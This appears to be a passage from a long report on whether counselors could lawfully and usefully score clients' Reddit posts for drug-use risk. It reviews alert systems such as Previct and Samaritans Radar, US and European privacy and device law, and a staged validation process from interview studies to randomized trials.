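Previct Alcohol, a Swedish system for people in treatment for alcohol use disorder, combines a portable breathalyzer with phone questionnaires. Since May 2021 it has also warned patients and caregivers when it predicts a relapse within three days. In *Evaluation of 6 years of eHealth data in the alcohol use disorder field*, Wallden, Dahlberg and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for the company behind the system, compared periods before and after the warnings began. After a prediction, relapses were 9% less common once people could see the warnings, and relapses lasting more than three days were 18% less common.

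In 2021 Previct issued 1,354 warnings, and relapses followed 384 of them. Wallden and colleagues estimate that without the warnings there would have been 420 to 460 relapses. That is one relapse prevented for every 18 to 38 warnings, which is worthwhile when responding to a warning takes only a text message or a phone call. About five relapses in six came without a warning. The comparison has no control group, and relapses across all patients became slightly more frequent between 2020 and 2022, so the estimate could easily be off. Still, of the three alcohol-monitoring tools with risk alerts for clinicians in *Current approaches using remote monitoring technology in alcohol use disorder (AUD)*, only Previct had reported results from clinical use.

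Recovery forums run by a treatment service come closest to the Reddit setting, because the program reads what people write to one another. *Detecting Recovery Problems Just in Time* (Kornfield, 2018) studied a phone app for people recovering from alcohol or drug problems, in which trained moderators answer members' messages. Human coders marked the messages that mentioned a problem with recovery, and a classifier trained on these labels had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82% on messages from a later group of patients.

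If 10 of every 100 messages mention a problem, the classifier would flag about 9 of those and 16 of the others, so a moderator could read 25 messages first instead of searching all 100. Most flags would be wrong, as in the counselor's case, but here a wrong flag only means that someone reads about thirty extra words. Kornfield therefore tuned the program to miss as few problems as possible. The study did not test whether moderators replied sooner or whether members then drank less. In an earlier trial, the app as a whole cut risky drinking days by more than half without these flags.

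Hello Sunday Morning, an Australian charity, made the same choice for Daybreak, its forum for people who want to drink less. Moderators there pass worrying posts to a clinical team. DataKind's *Advancing Alcohol Behavior Change with Data Science* describes a model that scores each post, with these results at different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Risky posts caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
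| 0.1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 90% |

The charity preferred a cutoff of 0.1. The results in the right-hand column are probably better than counselors would see in daily use, because the test sample presumably held more risky posts than usual. Fewer than one post in 1,000 was risky in the training data. At that rate, for 80% of flags to be correct, only about one in 5,000 harmless posts could be wrongly flagged.

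These forums succeed with fairly ordinary programs because they meet conditions that a counselor's app does not. Their members joined to get help with the problem the program looks for. Each flag refers to one message, which somebody reads the same day and usually answers with a kind reply.

### Alerts about strangers and students

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, tried something like outreach in 2014. Its Radar app searched tweets for phrases that might mean someone was struggling, and emailed an alert to any of that person's followers who had signed up. Samaritans says it launched the app on 29 October and suspended it on 7 November, after people with mental health problems raised serious concerns. The app monitored people without notifying them. Critics feared that people being monitored would censor themselves and lose a place where they found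 support, and that bullies could use the alerts to choose when to target them. Some said the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable, according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*.

Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the letter that the UK's data protection regulator sent to Samaritans about its Radar app. The letter cites media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine. It also says that people take an email from Samaritans seriously, so they see a tweet differently once the charity has attached an alert to it. A counselor would likewise see a Reddit post differently with a score beside it. Most of the people who tested Radar before its launch had some connection with the project, and many were eager for it to succeed. The regulator knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage, but the app ran for only nine days,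 too short a time to show harm or benefit.

Many American school districts go much further, using software such as Gaggle to scan what students write in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or drug use and alert staff. In Lawrence, Kansas, the software raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, the Associated Press reported in 2025. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nothing of concern, including more than 200 that came from homework. Administrators say such programs have helped them reach suicidal students in time. Some of those accounts are surely true, but they don't show how many students stopped writing honestly or what happened to those the software wrongly flagged. Students don't opt in to this scanning, so it is a poor model for a counselor who depends on what clients choose to tell her.

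### After a correct flag

Even a correct flag helps only if the counselor can follow it with something useful. The standard approach, according to Frimpong and Hlormenu, is to screen patients, talk briefly with those who screen positive and refer the serious cases to treatment. For drug use, the brief talk has a disappointing record. In 2014 a Boston team led by Richard Saitz reported on 528 primary care patients who had screened positive for drug use. Some got a 10-to-15-minute counseling session, some got a longer one and some got none. Six months later, all three groups were using their main drug on about the same number of days a month. Peter Roy-Byrne's team also found no benefit among 868 patients at clinics for low-income people in Washington State.

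A smaller trial in Los Angeles, led by Lillian Gelberg, did find that drug use fell by a few days a month. It enrolled only people whose use was risky but short of dependence, and they received a few minutes of advice from their own doctor and follow-up calls from a health coach. A counselor who already sees a client every week can offer far more than 15 minutes, so the two failed trials may understate what she could do. But they do show that finding drug use and having one good conversation about it are usually not enough.

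Medication has the strongest evidence of any treatment for opioid use disorder. Methadone and buprenorphine substantially lower the risk of death while patients take them. Most counselors can't prescribe either, so a flag for opioids is of little use unless the counselor can get the client an appointment with someone who can, preferably that week.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, recommends assigning a named person and a set of actions to each level of risk, because the benefit of risk lists depends on whether someone is responsible for following up. A trial at UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, will test overdose flags with prompts to primary care clinicians, according to its protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*.

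A counselor can write a one-page plan for using the score. For a flagged client, she would ask about the posts, give a short questionnaire, and arrange an assessment if the answers call for one. She should do most of that for an unflagged client as well, so the score mainly changes whom she asks first. The plan should also include removing the flag from the file if the assessment finds no disorder, because otherwise the next person who opens the file will start from the score again.

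## Consent, confidentiality and the rules that apply

A clinic may have no right to score people's posts, even if it has a good plan for acting on the scores. Platform contracts, professional codes, privacy law, medical device law and new AI laws all limit what it can do. Many of these rules have changed since 2023 and some differ by state, so a clinic needs a lawyer to check the current text before it scores anyone.

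### Collecting the posts

When Lu and colleagues gathered their data, anyone could download Reddit posts in bulk from Pushshift. Reddit closed that route to the general public in 2023 and introduced a program for researchers later that year. The program is limited to applicants from recognized institutions and reportedly offers little historical data (*The Accountability Paradox*, 2025).

*PETLP* (Vrakas et al., 2025) reprints Reddit's terms as they stood in 2025. Developers may not use Reddit data to train a model without Reddit's permission. Academics may use the data for non-commercial research, but they may not pass on the data or any model trained on it. A university team could therefore repeat the 2019 study and publish its accuracy figures, but giving the finished model to a clinic would break the terms, even if the clinic paid nothing. A company selling the app to counselors would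 need Reddit's explicit approval.

A platform's terms of service are a contract, so a developer who breaks them can lose access to the site or be sued. The European Union gives research organizations a right to mine text they can lawfully read, and a platform's contract cannot override it. Companies have a weaker right, which a platform can opt out of.

A client who pastes in her own posts avoids the limits on bulk access, but the model that scores them still had to be trained on somebody's posts. A developer without Reddit's permission could use posts from volunteers who sign a consent form and copy the posts over themselves, though the sample would be far smaller.

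X, formerly Twitter, has stricter rules. Its developer page *Restricted use cases* forbids developers to infer a user's health or store such an inference, and it lists no exception for users who consent. Developers may analyze posts in aggregate if they store no personal data. They could therefore use X posts to estimate risk across a region, but not to score one client.

Archived data sets keep posts that their writers later delete, as *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) points out. Some researchers therefore share pointers to posts instead of the text, as in *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) and *Decoding the Narratives* (2024), a study of drug experiences on Reddit. Other researchers must then fetch the text from Reddit, where deleted posts no longer appear. Deleting a post does not remove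 its influence on a model already trained on it.

### What a quotation can give away

To illustrate their models, Lu and colleagues printed several abridged passages from one heroin user's posts. They left out his username, but a reader can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine. If the search finds the post, the reader can see his username and whatever else he has written under it. Somebody who knows him might recognize him from the passages alone, and would then learn that the model rated him high-risk. Lu and colleagues do not say whether he knew about the excerpts or agreed to their use.

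Yuan's team, which studied similar forums, removed identifying details and paraphrased every quotation to prevent this kind of tracing. Paraphrasing alone may not be enough. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025), a study of job seekers' posts, searched for its own paraphrases on Google and Reddit and reworded them until the searches no longer led back to the originals. It also blurred or removed personal details. *Decoding the Narratives* goes further and removes drug names and slang.

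Readers can't check the evidence when a paper alters its quotations. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* includes a few real excerpts because exact wording can change a language model's output, but none of them contains personal information. A paper about heroin could also limit its exact quotations to posts without personal information and lose very little.

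### Are public posts free to study?

There is a reasonable argument for studying drug forum posts without consent. People choose to write where anyone can read, and they use invented names. Researchers could not realistically get consent from 125,194 users, and those who answered would not be typical. American research rules largely support this view. *r/ADHD* (2026) explains that its study does not count as human subjects research under the federal definition, because the researchers used archived public posts, contacted nobody, and collected no usernames or posting histories. *Patterns of Routes of Administration and Drug Tampering for Nonmedical Opioid Consumption* (2021) maintains that its study of opioid users on Reddit did not require consent and that users are unlikely to be identified.

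Universities handle ethics review of such studies differently. Yuan's team considered its study outside the scope of review, while *Decoding the Narratives*, which used similar data, received review board approval.

Critics reply that people who post publicly don't necessarily expect to be studied. Reddit users typically don't know that researchers are using their posts. *r/ADHD* itself accepts that privacy interests remain when people discuss stigmatized health problems under pseudonyms. Oh and colleagues add that someone's choice of forums and pattern of commenting can identify them even after researchers remove their name. They also quote European regulators' concern that large-scale collection may lead people to censor themselves. In a drug forum, someone might decide not to ask how to use naloxone.

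The argument for studying posts freely holds up well for research that reports only group results, but it doesn't extend to a counselor's app. The two studies that make the argument most clearly either collected no posting histories or reported only aggregate estimates, and they relied on users being hard to identify. Scoring one person requires that person's posting history, and the counselor knows who the person is and has a file on them.

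### Whether the counselor may look

Professional codes set stricter limits on counselors viewing clients' social media than the law sets for strangers. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics requires counselors to respect the privacy of clients' presence on social media unless clients consent to their viewing it. The code of NAADAC, the main US association for addiction professionals, has a similar rule. The National Association of Social Workers expects social workers to get consent before an electronic search, except to prevent serious and imminent harm or for other compelling professional reasons.

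A counselor who fears that a client is about to overdose may have grounds to look at the client's posts without consent, depending on her profession. Those grounds don't cover routine screening, which isn't an emergency. If she looks in secret, she can't raise what she learns with the client without admitting how she found out.

Consent means little if the client can't safely refuse. A client sent to counseling by a court may think that refusing will count against him, so the clinic should state in writing that refusing won't affect his care or any report to the court. The consent form should also state which posts the app will read, what outcome the score predicts (for the 2019 model, posting in a recovery forum), who will see the score and whether it goes in his file.

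The clinic also has to choose between asking the client for a username and asking him to select posts to share. A username gives the counselor access to everything he has written, including posts about sex, politics or the counselor. Selecting the posts himself lets him keep control, but he will probably leave out the ones he is most ashamed of, which will make the score less accurate. Letting him select seems better, since the counselor can still ask about drugs directly.

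### Minors and people named in the posts

State law determines whether a teenager can agree to addiction treatment without a parent's consent, and some states allow this from age 12. Under the federal rule for addiction treatment records, a teenager who could lawfully consent to the treatment alone also controls disclosure of the record, even to parents.

Public schools mostly fall under a different law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which lets parents see their child's education records until the child turns 18. FERPA exempts notes that a staff member keeps privately as a memory aid. A score in software that a vendor or colleague can open probably wouldn't be exempt, so a school counselor should assume that parents could ask to see it.

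Posts also contain information about people who never consented to its use. Maya, the invented student who asks r/Opiates about withdrawal because her brother uses heroin, can consent for herself but not for him. If the clinic saves her posts, her file will record his drug use, and anyone who reads it and knows the family will be able to identify him. The simplest protection is to delete the posts after the counselor and client discuss them, if the clinic's record-keeping rules allow it.

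### Who can see the score afterward

The protection for a score in the United States depends largely on who produced it.

| Who holds the score | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Addiction treatment program with federal assistance | 42 CFR Part 2, usually with HIPAA |
| Counselor who bills insurers electronically | HIPAA and state confidentiality law |
| Counselor who takes only private payment and sends no electronic claims | State confidentiality law, often without HIPAA |
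| Public school counselor | FERPA and state law |
| App that a person downloads for herself | Consumer protection law |

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US health privacy law. It lets a provider share records for treatment, payment and running the practice without the patient's specific permission. It gives extra protection to a therapist's separate notes on counseling sessions, but the definition of those notes excludes the results of clinical tests. A risk score is much more like a test result than notes on a conversation, so it would probably be shared along with the ordinary record.

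42 CFR Part 2 is the stricter federal rule on substance use treatment records. It covers federally assisted programs that present themselves as offering diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use disorders. Federal assistance includes taking Medicare payments or having tax-exempt status. A general counselor who happens to see a client with a drug problem is usually outside the rule.

The government revised Part 2 in 2024, and programs had to comply by February 16, 2026. A patient can now sign one consent covering all future treatment, payment and operations, and a HIPAA-covered provider who receives the record can mostly pass it on under HIPAA's rules. The revised rule still bars anyone from using the record against the patient in a civil, criminal or administrative case without the patient's consent or a special court order. This protection matters most to someone who fears prosecution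 or a custody fight, but it doesn't cover a general counselor's file. State law on therapists' confidentiality may help, but courts often make exceptions in custody cases.

If a Redditor pastes her posts into an app from an ordinary software company, neither HIPAA nor Part 2 normally applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act if the company breaks its promises. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users when their health data is exposed, including when the company itself shares the data without permission. In 2024 the FTC took action against Monument, an online alcohol treatment company, for giving users' health information to advertising platforms after promising to keep it confidential.

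Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm, a description that fits a drug-risk score. But the act exempts information that people have lawfully made public, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover a score based on public posts. A cautious developer would get consent anyway, or run the scoring on the user's own device and keep nothing.

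### Is the app a medical device?

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease can be a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance before selling it. Congress exempted some software that advises professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, sets out four conditions that software must meet to avoid regulation as a device.

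| Condition | A score from Reddit posts |
|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings | Probably meets it, since the input is text |
| It uses medical information about the patient | Doubtful: a report of withdrawal might count, but a tally of leisure words probably wouldn't |
| It supports a health care professional's judgment without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Doubtful: the output is a single risk figure |
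| The professional can review the basis for the recommendation | Unlikely if the model uses document vectors and 170 decision trees |

The FDA relaxed its approach to the third condition in January 2026. It now does not intend to act against software that gives only one answer when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, gives the example of software that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The relaxed approach covers this software, but not if it also uses genetic data without established relevance to the recommendation.

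Forum wording is much closer to the genetic data than to blood pressure. The FDA wants the relevance of the inputs to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research. Peer-reviewed studies of drug posts exist, but the FDA's definition also requires wide acceptance in the medical or scientific community, and researchers in this field mostly warn against clinical use. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not address tools built on novel data sources.

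The 2022 version of the guidance classed a very similar product as a device. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a transcript of that version, describes software that identifies patients with possible opioid addiction from medical information, family history, prescriptions and location. The 2026 list omits this example, but treating the omission as permission would be risky, because the four conditions in the law haven't changed and posts are a less established input than prescriptions. FDA's *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, a summary graphic based on the 2022 guidance, also lists risk scores for a disease among the outputs that make software a device.

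Meeting the fourth condition would be useful even to a developer who expects to need clearance. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, detailed enough for a professional to judge whether the people in the data resemble her own patients. The software should also point out missing inputs. For the 2019 classifier, the counselor would read that it was tested on 88 Reddit users whom no clinician had interviewed, and she might decide not to use it.

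The exemption covers only software for health care professionals, meaning people with a license, registration or certification to provide health care. The FDA names psychologists and clinical social workers, and licensed counselors would presumably qualify, but a school counselor with only an education credential might not. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, so the self-check app that Lu and colleagues proposed for Redditors does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against some low-risk apps for patients. Covington reports that the agency planned to revise its policy on such apps in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, so a developer should look for the newest version.

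### Laws on AI in therapy

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, mainly in response to chatbots acting as therapists, but the act also restricts how licensed professionals use AI. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, talk with clients as a therapist would, detect "emotions or mental states", or produce treatment recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.

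Whether a drug-risk score detects a mental state is debatable. A model that flags craving or hopelessness in posts comes close, but one that counts drug names may not. The act allows AI for "supplementary support", and its examples include analyzing anonymized data to track clients' progress, but not scoring a named client. An Illinois counselor would need legal advice before using such a score, and a signed consent form might not be enough.

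Nevada also passed a law in 2025 that largely limits mental health providers' use of AI to administrative tasks and bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. A counselor's use of a drug-risk score would probably not count as an administrative task.

### Europe's rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats public posts as personal data if somebody could identify the writer. Health data gets stronger protection, and Oh and colleagues explain that this protection also covers data from which someone could infer a person's health, even if the inference is wrong. Maya's score of 0.84 would therefore count as health data, although she has no drug problem. A clinic would need her explicit consent or another ground listed in the GDPR, such as providing health care under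 professional secrecy.

An exception applies to health data that people have clearly made public themselves. It arguably covers a post in r/OpiatesRecovery in which someone says he is addicted, but it does not cover a program's prediction of addiction based on a person's choice of words.

European law also limits decisions made solely by a computer when they significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose drug score determines whether a clinic accepts a client. These rules can also apply to American developers, because the GDPR covers organizations outside the EU that monitor the behavior of people in the EU, and a large Reddit data set will almost certainly include posts by some of them.

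The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems to those already in force under the GDPR. A counselor's app would count as high-risk because software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent review under European device law. Its maker would have to manage risks, check the quality and representativeness of the training data, and design the app so that users can overrule it and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates, to as late as August 2028 for devices, so a developer should confirm which date now applies.

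## The tests to pass before a counselor sees the score

A clinic that may lawfully score its clients' posts still needs evidence that doing so helps them. The seven tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and a score that fails one should not move on to the next until its builder has fixed it. Lu and colleagues did little of this testing, understandably, since they were exploring forum data and had no product to release. But the app they proposed would have reached counselors with only part of the first test done.

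| Test | In the 2019 study |
|---|---|
| Written statement of who gets a score, for what decision and with what follow-up | Partly: names the users, but no decision or follow-up |
| Fixed model checked against clinical interviews | No: forum label, 88 test users |
| Proof that the score adds to a short questionnaire | No |
| Error rates by group, and a rule for clients with few posts | A minimum number of posts, but no error rates by group |
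| Silent run in a clinic | No |
| Randomized trial | No |
| Monitoring, with conditions for withdrawal | No |

### Three checklists

Researchers who build medical prediction models have agreed on checklists that cover many of these tests. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on such a model should report, including its intended users, how the researchers chose the sample size and how well the model works in different groups of people. The list covers only reporting, so a paper could complete it honestly for a model that no clinic should use.

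*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a second tool, used to judge the model. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped under participants, inputs, outcome and analysis. Several apply directly to the 2019 study. Did the selection of people produce a representative data set? Would the inputs be available when somebody uses the model? If the researchers balanced the groups, did they test on data they had left unbalanced? The answer to the first and last of these is no.

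The third checklist, DECIDE-AI, covers the first small studies in which a tool affects real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. The items cover the people using the tool as much as the software, including the users' training, how often and why they disagreed with the output, and any errors or harm.

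### The written statement

The builder and the clinic should first write one page together stating whom the score is for, what it estimates, and what the clinic will do with it. For example, the score might be for adults who start counseling for anxiety or depression and agree to share a year of posts, and it might estimate the chance that a client currently has a substance use disorder. A client at 10% or above would get an assessment interview within two weeks, and everyone would get the usual questionnaire.

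The page passes only if it lists different actions for high and low scores. If a counselor reads it and says she would do the same thing either way, the project should stop there, after an afternoon's work.

The clinic must also be able to follow up with the clients the score flags. If one client in ten has a disorder, a score with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity flags about 300 of every 1,000 clients, 75 of them correctly. A clinic that can offer only 100 assessments must either raise the cut-off, which means missing more cases, or give up the plan.

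### The interview study

The next test compares the score with a clinical interview for every new client who fits the statement and consents, taken in order of arrival, because hand-picked clients tend to be the clear cases. Nobody may adjust the model's weights or cut-off after seeing these clients' results, and the interviewers must not see the posts or the score.

A standard formula, attributed to Buderer in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, gives the number of people needed. Suppose the builder expects a sensitivity of 0.75 and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence:

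people with the disorder = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 288

If one client in ten has the disorder, a study needs about 2,900 clients (288 / 0.10) to include 288 who have it. That study would also measure specificity to within 2 points, because about 2,600 of its clients would not have the disorder. The 2019 study had only 220 movers in its classifier sample.

All 2,900 clients must have posts that can be scored. If 53% of clients had enough text, as in the Philadelphia Facebook study, the researchers would have to approach about 5,400. At a clinic where one client in ten had ever written on Reddit, they would have to approach 29,000, which would make the study nearly impossible there. A margin of error of 10 points would lower the requirement to 72 people with the disorder and 720 clients with posts, but then if the result were 75%, the true figure could be as low as 65% or as high as 85%.

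Sensitivity is only one of the measures to estimate precisely. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating a sample size for each important measure, including calibration and net benefit, and using the largest. In their view, the usual rule of thumb of at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without is only a starting point. To show why, they simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model whose predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies. A small study can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

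The builder should set the pass mark before the first interview. A sensible pass mark requires the score to have a higher net benefit than assessing everyone or no one at the threshold in the written statement, even at the low end of its 95% range. If the score fails, the builder may retrain the model on these clients but must then test it on new ones.

Models built on social media posts often fail this test because of the people they were tested on. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a 2026 review, applied PROBAST+AI to studies that predict suicide risk. Of the first seven studies in its table, only one got a good rating for applicability. In the other six, the choice of participants lowered the rating.

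### What the score adds to a questionnaire

If every client in the interview study fills in a short questionnaire too, the builder can see what the score adds. If all 2,900 clients have posts and the questionnaire has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the questionnaire would find 232 of the 290 people with a disorder, miss 58, and correctly clear 2,349 people without one.

The next test is to run the score on everyone the questionnaire cleared. With 75% sensitivity and specificity, the score flags about 43 of the 58 cases the questionnaire missed and 587 of the 2,349 other people, or about 14 wrong flags for each additional case found. A clinic that would act at a 5% risk accepts up to 19 wrong flags per correct one, so the score passes. At a 10% threshold, the clinic accepts at most nine, so the score fails.

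The example overstates the score's benefit because it assumes that posts reveal a disorder as well in people who hid it on the questionnaire as in people who reported it. Some who hid it will have hidden it online too, or left those posts out when choosing what to share. The builder should also try lowering the questionnaire's cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more cases without anyone reading a client's posts, but it also produces more wrong flags. If it finds as many extra cases as the score does, with no more wrong flags, the clinic should use the questionnaire alone.

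### Error rates by group

A score can work well on average but badly for a particular group. Collins and colleagues ask for results, with uncertainty ranges, in key groups. For this score the obvious groupings are race, sex, age and language, and the builder needs both sensitivity and specificity for each group. For example, a program that counts English words will find almost nothing in posts written in Spanish and may rate their writer as low-risk for that reason alone.

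A model can easily pass this test by chance when a group is small. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) checked a model that reads infants' kidney scans. They report a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a range of 100% to 100%, and take the results across groups as support for the model's safety. But the test set contained only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 61%.

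To measure sensitivity to within 10 points in every group, the interview study needs about 72 people with the disorder per group, or about 720 clients at a 10% base rate. A clinic with few clients over 60 won't reach that number for them. It should label the score untested for those clients and withhold it until other clinics have added their own clients over 60 to the study. For groups with enough people, the score can pass if it beats the questionnaire alone in each group, at the same threshold.

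Clients with few posts also need a separate check. The builder can sort clients by how much they have written, find the amount below which errors climb, and have the software show "no score" for anyone under it. TRIPOD+AI includes an item on how users should handle missing inputs, which are normal for this app. The report should also give a sensitivity for the whole clinic, counting unscored clients who have a disorder as missed. If one client in ten can be scored, and posting is equally common among people with and without a disorder, a sensitivity of 75% among scored clients becomes 7.5% for the whole clinic.

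### The silent run

In a silent run, the finished software scores real clients as they arrive, but their counselors don't see the results. This tests the software where it will be used and reveals problems that earlier tests would miss.

Kwong and colleagues' model predicted whether a swollen kidney would need surgery, and it reached an AUC of 0.90 on held-back images. When they ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The team suspected that the new patients were younger and differed in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the file format. When the team saved the new images in the same format as the training images, the AUC rose to 0.84. After retraining, it was 0.92 on a further group of patients.

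Posts can mislead a model in many similar ways. A model trained on an archive may process edited posts, placeholders for deleted ones, or long passages the client was quoting from someone else.

The number of flags is the easiest warning sign to check. If the interview study implied 300 flags per 1,000 clients and the silent run produces 450, the builder should find out why before looking at anything else. Researchers then interview a sample of clients and check that accuracy falls within the range found earlier. Staff time also matters, because although Kwong and colleagues' program gave a result in under a minute, reading a year of posts behind a flag takes much longer.

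A builder will have to set most of these pass marks alone. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found no clear guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how teams run them, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the United States, the ethics board reviewing the trial must also consider whether the software is a medical device. A silent trial also needs an exception for emergencies, because a client's posts may describe a suicide plan. The consent form should state whether a person will read the posts during the trial and what that person would do.

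### Live use and the randomized trial

A few counselors should then use the score openly for some weeks, which is the stage DECIDE-AI covers. The aim is to find out whether they open it before forming their own view, how often they overrule it, and how clients react. Vasey and colleagues consider a comparison group optional at this stage and accept changes to the tool during the study if the researchers make them safely and report them.

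Few teams report this stage well. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) scored 19 early studies of AI for glaucoma against the checklist. On average, the studies covered 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. Some of the studies were published before the checklist, so the scores reflect what teams usually report more than failure to follow the checklist.

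The randomized trial tests whether clients end up better off, which is what matters to them. Clinics in both groups should give the questionnaire, and only one group should add the score, so that the questionnaire's benefits aren't mistaken for the score's. It is better to randomize whole clinics than single clients, because a counselor who has learned from some clients' scores will probably question her other clients differently.

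Suppose that 16% of clients with a disorder start treatment within six months under usual care, and that a useful score would raise this to 24%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

7.84 × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.08² ≈ 388 people with a disorder

At a 10% base rate, the trial needs nearly 3,900 clients per group, or about 7,800 in all, and more if it randomizes whole clinics. Interviewers can ask about the past twelve months at the end of the trial, so that the interview doesn't prompt anyone to seek treatment early.

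The clinic should count harms as carefully as benefits. Harms include clients who quit counseling, clients who delete their accounts, flags that reach a court, parent or employer, and disorders missed because a low score reassured the counselor. The score passes if more clients get treatment and stay in it, and these harms don't rise beyond limits the clinic set beforehand. If treatment rates don't rise, the clinic should drop the score, even if its AUC is high.

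### Monitoring and withdrawal

Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". Changes in drug slang alone can make a score that passed its tests one year fail them two years later. Before the first live score, the clinic should name the person responsible for noticing such failures.

Every flagged client gets an assessment, so the clinic learns whether each flag was right without extra work. If 25 in 100 flags were correct during the trial but only 12 of the latest 100 were, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. These assessments don't cover cases the score missed, so the clinic should also interview a random sample of unflagged clients every year.

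These conditions should take the score out of use at once:

- The share of correct flags drops below the level that the written statement requires.
- Somebody outside the clinic uses a score against a client.
- The platform withdraws permission to use its data.
- The builder changes the model, or a company updates a language model that the score depends on.

Whenever the model changes, the score has to go through the interview study again, or at least a silent run if the change is small. Withdrawing the score also means removing old scores from clients' files and telling counselors why, so that nobody keeps trusting them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for named owners and retirement plans but little direct evidence of how organizations retire a model.

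### Is this too slow?

This sequence of tests takes years, and people are dying of overdoses now. A network of clinics with 5,000 new clients a year, half of whom have posts and share them, would need more than a year for the interview study and about three more for the trial. A small charity could not pay for either. By the end, the model would be several years old, and the drugs on the street might have changed again. Clinics also already use many questionnaires that were never tested in a randomized trial.

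Some of this can be fixed. The interview study, the questionnaire comparison and the group checks can all use the same clients, and several clinics can pool their clients. If the protocol describes a yearly update in advance, the trial can test the updating along with the model.

A trial also doesn't have to delay a rollout. In the STORM trial, every veterans' medical center had to review its riskiest 1% of patients from the start, and only the timing of wider reviews, 9 or 15 months after the order, was assigned at random, according to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*. A clinic network could likewise introduce a counselor's score to its clinics in random order once the score has passed the silent run.

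Delaying a score to test it leads to more deaths only if the score would have prevented them, and nobody knows whether it would. Counselors can already ask every client about drugs, hand out naloxone and arrange medication for opioid addiction without a score. The objection to delay is strongest for uses where a mistake does little harm. A service that wants to rank forum members for an offer of naloxone could reasonably skip the randomized trial, but not the written statement or the accuracy check. A score that goes into a client's file should have to pass every test.
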